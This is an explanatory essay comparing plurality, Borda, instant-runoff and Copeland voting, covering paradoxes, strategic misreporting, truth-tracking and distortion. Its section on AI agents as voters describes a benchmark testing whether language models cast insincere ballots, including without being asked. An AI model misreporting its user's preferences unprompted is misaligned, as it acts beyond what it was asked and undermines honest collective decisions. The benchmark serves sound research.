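Instant-runoff violates the property that voters should never get a worse result by voting honestly than by staying home. Theorists call this the no-show paradox. Suppose 3 voters rank the candidates ABC, 4 rank them BCA and 5 rank them CAB. A is eliminated, its ballots pass to B, and B wins by 7 to 5. If two more ABC voters take part, A and C have five first places each and B has four. B is eliminated, its ballots pass to C, and C wins by 9 to 5. The two new voters rank C last, and B, their second choice, would have won if they had stayed home.

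The no-show paradox also occurred in Alaska, as Holliday and Pacuit note. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,989 to 79,434. By voting, they helped elect Peltola, whom they ranked below both Republicans.

Plurality and Borda can't produce the no-show paradox if any tie-break follows a fixed list. When a new voter prefers the current winner x to y, the new ballot adds at least one point to x's lead over y under Borda and never reduces that lead under plurality, so y cannot overtake x.

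Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and always names a single winner will sometimes give a voter a worse result for turning up, which is called the no-show paradox. His proof needed 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) used software for solving logic problems to find a proof with 12. They also used it to construct a rule that avoids the paradox with four options and up to 11 voters, which shows that 12 is the minimum.

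Copeland is a different rule from that computer-built one, and it can fail with only three options and six voters. Suppose the first five voters submit 2 BAC, 1 ACB and 2 CBA ballots. B beats A by 4 to 1, A beats C by 3 to 2 and C beats B by 3 to 2, so all three tie. Then a sixth voter submits ABC. B still beats A, by 4 to 2, and now ties with C. B has 1½ points, A has 1 and C has ½, so B wins alone, and A has gone from joint winner to loser because one more person ranked it first.

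This happens because the new ballot also ranks B above C, which removes B's only defeat. B's large win over A then decides the result. Copeland can't fail like this if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after a voter joins. To change the winner from x to y, the new ballot would have to turn x's win over y into a defeat, which requires ranking y above x.

A rule called maximin elects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest. Moulin showed that it avoids the paradox when there are three options and a fixed order for breaking ties. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove that, among three-option rules that always elect Condorcet winners and give the same result when every ballot is doubled, only versions of maximin avoid the paradox. On the five ballots above, maximin ties B and C and excludes A, which has the largest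 defeat.

Holliday and Pacuit do not think Moulin's theorem is a strong objection to electing Condorcet winners. A new voter who prefers x to y may rank a third option above x, which strengthens that option against x, so they see no reason why x must keep winning. They are troubled instead when an option loses because new voters rank it first, or wins because new voters rank it last.

Plurality and Borda still meet this narrower standard, but instant-runoff meets only half of it. Under instant-runoff, new ballots that rank the winner first can't make it lose, because they don't change any other option's count while the winner is still in. But new ballots that rank C last can make C win, as in the example of the two ABC voters. Copeland can fail in both ways, according to Holliday and Pacuit, and the six ballots show the first. Their defense of Condorcet winners therefore doesn't extend to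 Copeland. They propose Split Cycle instead, which discards the narrowest win in each cycle and elects whoever is left undefeated.

Split Cycle passes these tests and resists clones, but it can leave ties that are hard to resolve. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no rule can have all four of these properties: it always elects the Condorcet winner, it resists clones, it never makes a winner lose because new voters rank it first, and a fixed number of extra ballots can settle any tie.

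### Lower choices

Voters may also worry that their lower choices will hurt their favorite. This can't happen under instant-runoff, which uses those choices only after the favorite has been eliminated, or under plurality, which ignores them.

Under Borda, changing the order of a voter's lower choices can make their favorite lose. C wins the venue count by one point, but if the two colleagues who ranked the options CBDA had ranked them CDBA, D would have beaten their favorite, C, by 23 points to 22. The same can happen under Copeland when there is a cycle. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, all three options tie. If the first voter had submitted ACB instead, C would have beaten both A and B, and that voter's favorite, A, would have lost.

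Under instant-runoff, listing lower choices cannot hurt a voter's favorite, but it can still give that voter a worse winner. Felsenthal gives an example with 33 ABCD, 29 BACD, 24 CBAD and 17 DCBA ballots. D is eliminated first and its ballots pass to C, so B is eliminated next and A wins. If the 17 DCBA voters had listed only D, C would have been eliminated after D, and B, whom they prefer to A, would have won. Under all four rules, voters can also gain by misreporting their order.

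### Combining groups

If the same option wins in both of a company's offices, it should also win when the offices pool their ballots. It does under plurality and Borda, because each option's combined score is the sum of its scores in the two offices.

Under instant-runoff, two offices can each elect the same candidate, but their combined ballots can elect a different one. Suppose the first office has 3 ABC, 4 BCA and 5 CAB ballots. A is eliminated, its ballots go to B, and B beats C by 7 to 5. The second office has 3 ABC and 4 BCA ballots, so B wins with four of seven first places. When the ballots are combined, B has eight first places, A six and C five. C is eliminated, its ballots go to A, and A beats B by 11 to 8.

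Copeland also fails, as does every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two groups of voters. In the first, two voters rank the options ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB, so the majority preferences form a cycle and all three options tie. In the second, one voter ranks them ABC and two rank them BAC, so B wins. B is the only option that wins in both groups, but when all nine ballots are combined, A beats each rival by 5 to 4 and wins.

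Any other rule that elects Condorcet winners must also choose at least one winner in the cycle. Whichever option it chooses, relabeling the options in the second group can make that option the only winner there, but another option beats it when the two groups are combined.

H. Peyton Young's theorem of 1975 identifies the rules that remain. It covers rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. Such a rule is a scoring rule, which awards fixed points for each position, if and only if it meets two further conditions:

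- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups have any winners in common, those options, and no others, win when the groups combine.
- **Continuity:** if one group elects A and another elects B, enough copies of the first group added to the second will elect A.

Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, so both satisfy reinforcement and continuity. A group that insists on these two properties must give up any guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner. It still has to decide how many points each position is worth, since every scoring rule satisfies both.

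### Reversing every ballot

If every colleague had misread the instructions and ranked the venues from worst to best, the assistant would have to reverse all the ballots. The venue profile would become 3 BCDA, 3 BDCA, 4 ACDB, 2 ADBC and 1 ABDC. Plurality elects A on these ballots by 7 to 6, and it also elects A on the originals, because it counts only first places and A has both the most first places and the most last places on the original ballots.

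Under Borda and Copeland, an option that is the sole winner cannot also be the sole winner when every ballot is reversed. With n ballots and m options, reversal turns a Borda score of s into n(m − 1) − s and a Copeland score of s into m − 1 − s, so the option with the highest score ends up with the lowest. On the reversed venue ballots, Borda elects B and Copeland elects A, each of which came last under the same rule on the original ballots.

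Instant-runoff satisfies reversal symmetry on the venue ballots, where it elects B originally and A after the ballots are reversed. It fails on 2 ACB, 1 BAC and 2 CBA because A wins both times. On the original ballots, B is eliminated first and A beats C by 3 to 2. On the reversed ballots, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 3 to 2.

### Which failures matter in which settings

Counting the failures is a poor way to compare the rules, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are much worse. Felsenthal, who warns that such totals can mislead, lists six paradoxes each for plurality and Borda, seven for Copeland and nine for instant-runoff.

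Felsenthal would reject a rule for any of four failures, however rare: electing an option that everyone ranks below the same rival, electing one that a majority ranks last, passing over one that a majority ranks first, and making a winner lose because some voters ranked it higher. That excludes plurality, Borda and instant-runoff, and leaves Copeland. Felsenthal says there is wide agreement on this list, but someone who judges options by average position would not accept the third item, which is the only one that counts against Borda. The setting in which a rule will be used seems a better guide to choosing one than this list.

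Clones, or near-duplicate options, matter most when anyone can add an option. Plurality then discourages a group from proposing two good versions of the same idea, while Borda rewards a group for proposing many. Under both rules, someone needs to merge near-duplicates before the vote, including when the options are responses from one AI model. Instant-runoff needs this merging least of the four rules.

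An option can drop out after the vote, as when a hotel fills up or a job candidate accepts another offer. If there is a Condorcet winner and it remains available, the Copeland result stands without a recount. Under plurality, Borda count and instant-runoff, the winner may change if a losing option withdraws.

The no-show paradox matters in public elections and open polls, where people choose whether to vote, but not in a committee whose members all vote. Reinforcement doesn't matter when there is only one group of voters. It matters more to an organization that announces results branch by branch, because members will find it hard to accept that an option won in every branch but lost overall.

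Instant-runoff's worst failures depend on which option is eliminated before the last round. These failures are mostly theoretical when there are two strong options and several weak ones, because a few ballots cannot change that elimination. They are a practical concern when three or more options have similar strength, as in Burlington and Alaska.

Plurality is risky when many people can't accept one of the options, because it ignores which option voters rank last. Borda count, instant-runoff and Copeland never elect a Condorcet loser, so they never elect an option that a majority ranks last.

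Most of Copeland's failures occur only in cycles, and Felsenthal considers such failures more tolerable. They should be very rare in large electorates, since *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* found a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of the elections it simulated from US survey data. But about a quarter of small online polls have no Condorcet winner, so a committee using Copeland should expect these failures occasionally.

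## How misreported preferences change the result

The counts so far assume that all 13 colleagues submitted honest rankings. Under the Borda count, one of the three who ranked the venues ADCB could get a better result by submitting DABC, because D would then win instead of C. Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under all four rules, but the rules differ in how many people have to misreport, what those people need to know, and how often it is possible.

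### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Their result covers any rule that always picks a single winner from the rankings, doesn't use chance, and allows at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator who always gets their way, or there is at least one profile in which some voter gets a better result by misreporting. All four rules here meet these conditions once they have a fixed way of breaking ties.

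Dropping one of the conditions can avoid the problem, though this has drawbacks. With only two options, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. A group could also draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, so no voter can gain by lying. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested this lottery on elections they built from German survey data. The lottery elected the candidate with the highest total rating only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for plurality.

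The theorem guarantees only that each rule has at least one profile where a voter can gain by misreporting. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that this tells us little about how often voters have such an opportunity or how hard it is to spot. Many profiles offer none. Durand (2026) gives an example in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* with 5 BAC, 4 ACB and 2 CAB ballots. A wins under Borda and instant-runoff, and no group of voters can get a winner they prefer under either rule by misreporting. Plurality elects B on the same ballots, but the two CAB voters can make A win by putting A first.

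### A misreport under each rule

On the venue ballots, a few people can change the result under any of the four rules:

| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | A | C's three supporters put B first | B, by 7 to 6 |
| Borda count | C | One ADCB voter sends DABC | D, by 22 to 21 |
| Instant-runoff | B | Two of A's supporters put C first | C, by 9 to 4 |
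| Copeland | D | One ACDB voter sends ACBD | C, if Borda points break the tie |

Under plurality, voters can gain by abandoning a favorite that cannot win. C's three supporters all rank A last, so they gain by voting for B, but all three have to switch because two would only bring B level with A. They need to know little more than the first-place totals, which a quick poll would show. Agreeing on a candidate is harder, because B's four supporters also rank A last and could switch to C instead. If both groups switched, C would have four votes and B three, and A would still win with six.

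Under Borda count, voters can help a candidate by ranking a rival lower than they sincerely would. The ADCB voter cannot make A win but prefers D to C, and C leads D by one point. Submitting DABC instead gives D an extra point and takes one from C. Either change alone would produce a tie. The voter needs to know that C and D are the leaders and that the gap is small, but not how each person voted. Green-Armytage and colleagues call this kind of misreport "burying" and the kind used under plurality "compromising".

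Instant-runoff also rewards compromising. A's supporters all rank B, the winner on honest ballots, last. If two of them put C first, C has five first places, A and B have four each, and D has none. D is eliminated, A and B tie for last, and C wins whichever of them goes next. If only one supporter did this, the result would depend on how the group breaks a tie between B and C. A poll of first choices wouldn't tell A's supporters enough to try this, because they have to know that A would lose the last round and that C would win it in A's place. They also have to agree on whom to put first instead of A, since three of them prefer D to C, and D would beat B by 7 to 6 if all six put D first.

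A voter needs the most information to misreport successfully under Copeland. The ACDB voter prefers C to D but cannot change D's 7 to 6 win over C, because the ballot already ranks C higher. The voter can only hurt D by making it lose to another option. Moving B above D, to give ACBD, does this and leaves B, C and D with two wins each. C wins if Borda points break the tie, with 22 to D's 20 and B's 18, but B, which this voter ranks last, wins if the tie goes to the option with the most first places. The voter therefore needs to know both the pairwise margins and the tie-break rule. A CBDA voter can help C more safely by submitting CBAD, which makes D lose to A and leaves only C and D tied for the lead.

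In the first three cases, more people prefer the new winner to the old one than the other way round. This pattern arises because, under all four rules, a majority that acts together can elect any option it likes. If the honest winner loses a pairwise contest to another option, the majority that prefers that option can elect it instead. When the four rules pick four different winners, at most one can be a Condorcet winner, so a coalition could overturn at least three of the results.

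Green-Armytage and colleagues use the same property to prove that changing such a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never makes a result vulnerable to misreporting if it was safe before. Some results are still vulnerable, as in the Copeland example, where the misreport replaces a Condorcet winner and leaves a majority worse off.

### How often a coalition could change the result

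A result is open to coalitional manipulation if some group of voters, by changing their ballots, could get a winner that all of them prefer. Green-Armytage and colleagues checked this in 126,637 three-candidate elections, built from the ratings that respondents in 610 German surveys gave to politicians. They did not test Copeland by name. With three options and no tied contests, though, Copeland needs a tie-break only in a cycle, so Copeland plus a tie-break is the same as a rule that they did test:

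| Rule | Share of elections that no coalition could change |
| --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff | 98.0% |
| Copeland, with ties broken by instant-runoff | 98.0% |
| Copeland, with ties broken by first places | 80.0% |
| Plurality | 77.5% |
| Copeland, with ties broken by Borda points | 76.9% |
| Borda count | 62.3% |

Although more than 90% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, the tie-break matters a lot because the way to attack a Condorcet winner under Copeland is to create a cycle. The tie-break then determines whether the attackers gain anything. With three options, a group that uses Copeland and worries about strategic voting should break ties by instant-runoff.

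Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, gets a similar figure for instant-runoff from larger electorates and up to 11 options. No coalition could change the instant-runoff winner in 95.9% of 11,215 profiles from Netflix users' film ratings and 96.3% of 10,044 profiles from US elections. The profiles are not all independent, because they are slightly altered copies of 2,243 Netflix originals and 162 election originals.

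This is because the winner usually has more than an equal share of first places in every set of options that includes it: more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Durand calls such an option a super Condorcet winner. Suppose C is one, and a coalition of voters who all rank D above C tries to make D win. While D is still in the count, C's first places all come from voters outside the coalition, who have no reason to change their ballots. C therefore keeps more than an equal share of first places, so it can't be last and can't be eliminated before D. About 94% of the Netflix profiles and 96% of the election profiles had a super Condorcet winner.

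Durand's 2026 paper compares many more rules, using a simple model in which a share of voters hold the same ranking and everyone else picks one at random. Each rule has a threshold for that share. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always change the result if the share is below the threshold, and almost never if it is above.

For plurality with four options, the threshold takes only a few lines to find. If a share t of voters hold the common ranking, its top option gets t + (1 − t)/4 of the first places. Half of the remaining voters, or (1 − t)/2, prefer any given rival. They can elect that rival if their share is the larger one, which is the case when t is below one fifth. The thresholds for other numbers of options are:

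| Options | Instant-runoff | Plurality | Copeland | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0% | 14% | 0% to 25%, depending on the tie-break | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% | 25% | 73% |

This model predicts the order of the rules well, even though nobody votes the way it assumes. With five options, Durand finds nearly the same order on the Netflix and election ballots, but coalitions could change far fewer of the election results. Borda becomes more vulnerable to coalitions as options are added. Under instant-runoff, coalitions could change less than 12% of the results on the Netflix ballots, whatever the number of options.

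These rates measure how often voters could change the result by misreporting their preferences. In an election with 50,000 voters, changing the result could require thousands of people to cast the right insincere ballots, while on the venue ballots it takes between one and three. Small groups may also lack the clear leader that protects instant-runoff. Durand's simulations suggest that when every ranking is equally likely, coalitions can still change a fair share of instant-runoff results however many people vote. The venue ballots are similarly less protected, since B has four of the 13 first places once D is out, less than a third.

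### What one voter can do with partial information

A committee member usually acts alone and doesn't know exactly how the others will vote. Holliday and colleagues studied this case by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and one kind of partial information, such as the first-place totals or which candidate wins each pairwise contest, then chose a ballot from all possible rankings. The researchers measured the average gain over honest voting, as a fraction of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. They tested eight rules, including plurality, Borda and instant-runoff but not Copeland.

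Borda was easy to exploit. Networks needed to know only who won each pairwise contest, and they could be smaller than the networks needed to exploit some other rules. Instant-runoff held up well against networks with partial information, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain more by misreporting under it than under some of the other rules. Knowing the first-place totals helped against plurality, but with six candidates it was almost no help against any other rule.

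Minimax (introduced earlier as maximin) and Split Cycle, which both always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, had the lowest overall rates of gain. When the researchers placed voters and candidates at random on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks could not gain from misreporting under either rule. The same result cannot be assumed for Copeland. Black's rule also elects every Condorcet winner, but it uses Borda when there is none, and it proved much easier to exploit. Copeland with a Borda tie-break works in much the same way and probably shares this weakness.

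These results for instant-runoff conflict less with the coalition studies than they seem to. A single voter matters only when the count is very close, when one ballot can change the order of elimination. Someone who knows all the ballots can use that, but someone with a rough poll usually can't tell which change to their own ranking would help.

### Whether hard arithmetic protects a rule

Computer scientists have suggested a different safeguard: finding a useful misreport might take too long. According to *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), Bartholdi and Orlin proved that finding one is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which is instant-runoff when there is one seat to fill. Few other common rules are NP-hard to manipulate when all votes count equally and the voter knows the other ballots.

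Under plurality, Borda and Copeland, a simple method works for a single voter who wants to make a particular option win. The voter ranks that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without matching or passing its score. For example, the ADCB voter may want D to win under Borda. The other 12 ballots give A 15 points, B 17, C 21 and D 19. Ranking D first brings it to 22. C can't go second, because it would reach 23, but A can. C can't go third either, because it would tie with D at 22, so B goes third and C goes last. The resulting ballot is DABC, the misreport in the table.

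NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of options grows. Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, notes that manipulation may often be easy in practice. With few options it is easy, because a computer can try every ballot. Four options allow 24 rankings and five allow 120. Even if A's six supporters plan their ballots together, they have only 475,020 combinations to choose from, and a laptop can check them all. With ten options, one voter has more than 3.6 million rankings, which is tedious but still possible to check. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, is also NP-hard to manipulate, yet Holliday and colleagues' networks learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three models of voters' preferences.

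In a group the size of the 13 colleagues, not knowing the other ballots therefore protects against misreporting much better than the difficulty of working out which false ballot would help.

### AI agents as voters

An AI agent that votes on someone's behalf removes most of the effort of misreporting. Few colleagues would work through 24 possible ballots to get a slightly better venue, but an agent that can run code would do it in a moment if its user asked for the best achievable result.

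*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for strategic misreporting. A language model receives its own true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-break, then casts a ballot. The 600 elections have three to five options and cover the four rules compared here plus approval voting. A profitable misreport exists in exactly half of them. A program checks every possible ballot, so the scoring needs no human judgment. The instructions come in four versions: one asks for a sincere vote, one asks for the best possible winner, one reminds the model that honest voting matters, and one gives it the role of an expert in voting theory.

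The paper gives exact baselines but no results from language models. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random finds a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections that have one. The figure is 30% for instant-runoff, 27% for plurality, 22% for Copeland and 13% for Borda. These baselines measure only the share of possible ballots that work, so Borda's low figure doesn't show that it is the hardest rule to exploit, and the neural networks found the opposite. A useful Borda misreport can be rare and still easy to find, as the step-by-step method shows. The figures also don't measure how often a chance to gain arises, because the researchers fixed that at one half.

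An agent that can run code should always find the best ranking to submit, since every ballot is visible and there are at most 120 rankings to check. It would be more useful to learn whether a model misreports without being asked to, and whether the reminder about honesty stops it.

The benchmark has only one strategic voter, but a group in which everyone uses an agent could have many. Suppose the colleagues use the Borda count, and the agents of all three ADCB voters separately work out that submitting DABC would make D beat C. The agents of C's three supporters expect one such misreport and submit CBAD to protect C, which would work if only one ADCB voter switched. Because all three switch, B wins with 21 points, ahead of D with 20, C with 19 and A with 18. B had the lowest score on the honest ballots, and the three ADCB voters rank it last.

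## Whether one of the different winners is the right one

Even if every colleague ranks the venues honestly, plurality picks A, instant-runoff B, the Borda count C and Copeland D. The political scientist William Riker took splits like this as evidence that a group has no collective will that a vote could reveal.

### Riker's argument and Mackie's reply

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) quotes the core of Riker's 1982 book *Liberalism against Populism*. An observer who knew every voter's true tastes, whom Riker calls Zeus, still could not predict the group's choice without knowing how it counts the votes. This would matter little if one method were clearly the fairest, but Arrow's theorem shows that every method breaks some reasonable condition. The winner is therefore partly a product of the method, and calling it "what the group wants" attributes the method's effect to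 the group.

Riker illustrated the point with a real case in which scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. One set of trajectories won under two counting methods, another won under two other methods, and a third would have won under plurality.

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains why Riker also rejected the weaker claim that D is the group's will under the rule it has adopted, while C would be its will under another. Voters can misreport their preferences and whoever sets the agenda can steer the result, so under any rule, nobody can tell whether the winner reflects honest opinions. Riker concluded that elections are useful for removing bad officials, but not for finding out what the people want.

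The political theorist Gerry Mackie wrote the most detailed reply. *Democracy Defended* (2003) argues that cycles and manipulation are too rare, harmless or easily remedied to undermine democracy. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) adds that the common rules disagree in contrived examples but tend to agree on real preferences, because people who live in the same world rank things in similar ways. The rules also share two aims, which Mackie calls equality (giving each voter the same weight) and centrality (reaching an outcome near the center of opinion). Mackie also accuses Riker of wrongly inferring that, because undetected manipulation may be possible in any single vote, it is possible in all of them together.

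Recounts of large public elections mostly support Mackie, although about a quarter of small online polls have no Condorcet winner. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case, because the studies that find few cycles cover short lists of options. If an assembly instead divides a budget among three purposes, and each member prefers compromises to extremes, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and when one does, a tiny change in preferences can remove it. With several amounts to adjust, some majority can nearly always find a trade that all its members prefer.

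Mackie's evidence shows that the choice of rule seldom matters, which is reassuring for someone designing an election. But even if the rules almost never disagreed, that would not tell the 13 colleagues which venue to book, because the rules have already picked different winners from their ballots.

Riker's argument has the opposite weakness, because voters' rankings can rule out some options even when the methods disagree on the winner. In the 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 13 voters rank A last and every voter ranks B above D, so the only real dispute is between B and C.

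The pairwise table narrows the venue choice in the same way. D beats A and also gets more votes than A against both B and C. C beats B by 9 to 4 and gets the same number of votes as B against A and against D. D therefore ranks above A, and C above B, whether we count pairwise majorities or add up the pairwise votes. Only someone who gives extra weight to first places can still defend A or B, though seven of the 13 people rank A last. The table doesn't settle the choice between C and D, because D beats C but C does better than D against B.

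To choose between C and D, the group needs a standard from outside the ballots, such as which venue is more likely to be best, which would satisfy people more, or which rule they had agreed to use.

### If one option really is the best

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) contrasts two views of voting. In one, people want different things and voting is a way to reach a compromise. In the other, some options really are better and each ballot is an imperfect estimate of which. Engineers ranking four possible causes of a fault fit the second view, because the fault may have only one true cause, regardless of how they vote.

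Condorcet's model assumes that each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of putting any two options in the right order, and errs independently of the others. With two options and no prior reason to favor either, a lead of g votes makes the majority's choice (p/(1 − p))^g times as likely as the other to be the better one. A one-vote lead is therefore no stronger evidence than one voter's opinion. If p is 0.6, the majority has a 60% chance of being right after a 7 to 6 vote and an 88% chance after a 9 to 4 vote.

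With more than two options, the model assigns a likelihood to each complete ranking. Each pairwise judgment that contradicts a ranking multiplies that ranking's likelihood by φ = (1 − p)/p, so the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest contradictions. Kemeny's rule chooses this ranking. For the venues, it is DCBA, which contradicts 34 of the 78 pairwise judgments on the 13 ballots.

D comes first in that ranking but is not necessarily the venue most likely to be best. Each venue's chance of being best depends on the combined likelihood of all six rankings that put it first. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that the Borda winner is sometimes a better estimate of the best option than the Condorcet winner. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, report that Young's analysis appears to be flawed and that Ariel Procaccia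 and colleagues later corrected it. In the corrected version, the option most likely to be best is a Borda winner when p is close to one half, and comes first in a Kemeny ranking when p is close to 1.

The result for very noisy ballots follows from a short calculation. If p is close to one half, φ is close to 1, and φ^k is roughly 1 − k(1 − φ). With this approximation, the total likelihood of the rankings that put x first depends only on their total number of contradictions. Contradictions among the other options add the same amount for every choice of x, because the rankings include each order of a pair as often as its reverse. The totals therefore differ only in the number of votes against x in its pairwise contests, and the option with the fewest such votes has the highest Borda score.

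When ballots are accurate, the majority in each head-to-head contest is probably right. A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny ranking, because moving it up past any rival removes more contradictions with the ballots than it adds. Copeland therefore picks the option most likely to be best if voters are accurate enough and there is a Condorcet winner.

For the venues, the model gives these chances of being the best:

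| Chance that a voter orders two venues correctly | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 18% | 13% | 36% | 33% |
| 60% | 12% | 5% | 41% | 42% |
| 70% | 5% | Under 1% | 36% | 59% |

C is the most likely to be right if voters' accuracy is below about 59%, and D is if it is higher. A is always less likely than D, and B is always less likely than C, so neither the plurality winner nor the instant-runoff winner is the most likely at any level of accuracy. Elkind and Shah suggest a rule for groups that don't know how accurate their members are. It returns every option that is the most likely at some level of accuracy, which here means C and D.

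These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, which may not hold here. Every colleague ranks A either first or last. If they were making independent errors about one true ranking, some would probably have put A in the middle, so they seem to differ in taste rather than accuracy. Independence can also fail if everyone has read the same review, because the same error then appears on many ballots. As Mackie notes, if voters do worse than chance, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

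### Which rules can be estimates of the truth

Condorcet's model is only one account of how voters make mistakes. Conitzer and Sandholm start from each rule and ask whether any pattern of errors would make it a maximum-likelihood estimator, meaning that it always picks the outcome that makes the observed ballots most probable. They require voters' errors to be independent and to follow the same pattern, because without independence every rule would qualify.

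| Rule | Can estimate the best option | Can estimate the true ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes |
| Instant-runoff | No | Yes |
| Copeland | No | No |

Suppose, as in the proof for Borda, that the truly best option is twice as likely to appear in any place on a ballot as in the place just below. With four options, it comes first with probability 8/15, second with 4/15, third with 2/15 and last with 1/15. The likelihood that an option is best is then proportional to 2 raised to its Borda score. C has one more point than D, so it is twice as likely to be the best venue.

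The same proof justifies plurality if a voter is twice as likely to rank the best option first as to rank it in any other given place. This assumption is hard to believe, because a voter who doesn't rank the best option first would then be just as likely to rank it last as second.

Instant-runoff and Copeland cannot be maximum likelihood estimators of the best option, because likelihoods from separate groups of ballots multiply. If the same option is most likely to be best given each of two groups' ballots, it must also be most likely given the pooled ballots. But under either rule, an option can win in both groups and lose when their ballots are pooled. Instant-runoff can still estimate a complete ranking, in reverse order of elimination. If two groups eliminate the options in the same order, the option with the fewest first places in each group also has the fewest in the pool, and the same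 holds at every later step. However, this estimate requires an extreme pattern of errors, in which voters put the truly worst option first far less often than they make any other mistake.

These results show only that some pattern of errors would justify plurality, not that plurality is a better guide to the truth than Copeland. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their patterns are. Mackie cites work by List and Goodin in which plurality tracks the truth fairly well, but not quite as well as Borda, instant-runoff or pairwise majorities. A group that wants the right answer should find out what mistakes its members tend to make before it chooses a rule.

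### If the aim is to satisfy people

If the colleagues simply have different tastes, the best venue could be the one that gives them the most satisfaction in total. Rankings don't show how much anyone cares. Suppose each colleague has one unit of satisfaction to spread over the venues, in amounts that fit their ranking. These are the totals under four assumptions:

| How colleagues spread their satisfaction | A | B | C | D |
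| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it on their first choice | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Evenly over all four for A's supporters, all on the first choice for everyone else | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| In equal steps from first place to last | 3 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| Half on each of their top two | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each venue is best in one row, so the ballots alone cannot identify the most satisfying one. Researchers instead ask how bad a rule's choice could be. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the total satisfaction from the best option to the total from the rule's winner. If a rule has a distortion of 4, its winner always provides at least a quarter of the highest possible total.

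Alipour and Goyal (2026) summarize the classical results in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. These results assume that every ballot matches its voter's satisfaction exactly and that each voter's satisfaction adds up to 1 across the options. Plurality's distortion then grows with the square of the number of options, and no rule without randomness has distortion that grows more slowly. With n voters and m options, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. Each of those voters gets at least 1/m satisfaction from it, so its total is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 16 for four options.

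Borda and Copeland have no limit. In the first row of the table, the Copeland winner D satisfies nobody, while A scores 6. The same can happen under Borda. On the ballots ABCD, CBDA and DBAC, B wins with 6 points, and the others get 4 each. But if voters care only about their first choice, B is worth nothing to any of them.

Instant-runoff's distortion has a high but finite limit. In the last round, the winner has at least half of the ballots. Each elimination can at most double the winner's count, because the eliminated option had no more ballots than the winner. The winner therefore had at least n/2^(m − 1) first places in the first round, so the distortion is at most m × 2^(m − 1).

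For example, suppose 5 voters put A first, 4 put D first and A second, 8 put C first and A second, and 16 put B first. D is eliminated, then C, and A beats B by 17 to 16. If A's five supporters are indifferent and everyone else cares only about their first choice, A's total is 1.25 and B's is 17.25, a ratio of nearly 14. With more voters and options, the same pattern gives ratios of at least m × 2^(m − 2). With ten options, instant-runoff's distortion is therefore between 2,560 and 5,120, compared with at most 100 for plurality.

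By this measure plurality is the best of the four, even though it can elect a Condorcet loser. Alipour and Goyal show that this result depends on assuming that ballots are exact. In their model, a voter who values x at u and y at v, both between 0 and 1, ranks x above y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))). A higher β means more accurate ballots. If β is 5, a voter ranks an option worth 1 above an option worth 0 99% of the time, but ranks two options whose values differ by 0.2 in the right order only 73% of the time.

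| Rule | Distortion with exact ballots | Distortion with noisy ballots and a very large electorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Grows as m² | At least about e^β/2 − 1 or m/2 − 1, whichever is smaller |
| Borda count | No limit | At most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) |
| Instant-runoff | Between m × 2^(m − 2) and m × 2^(m − 1) | Not among the rules Alipour and Goyal analyze |
| Copeland | No limit | At most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) |

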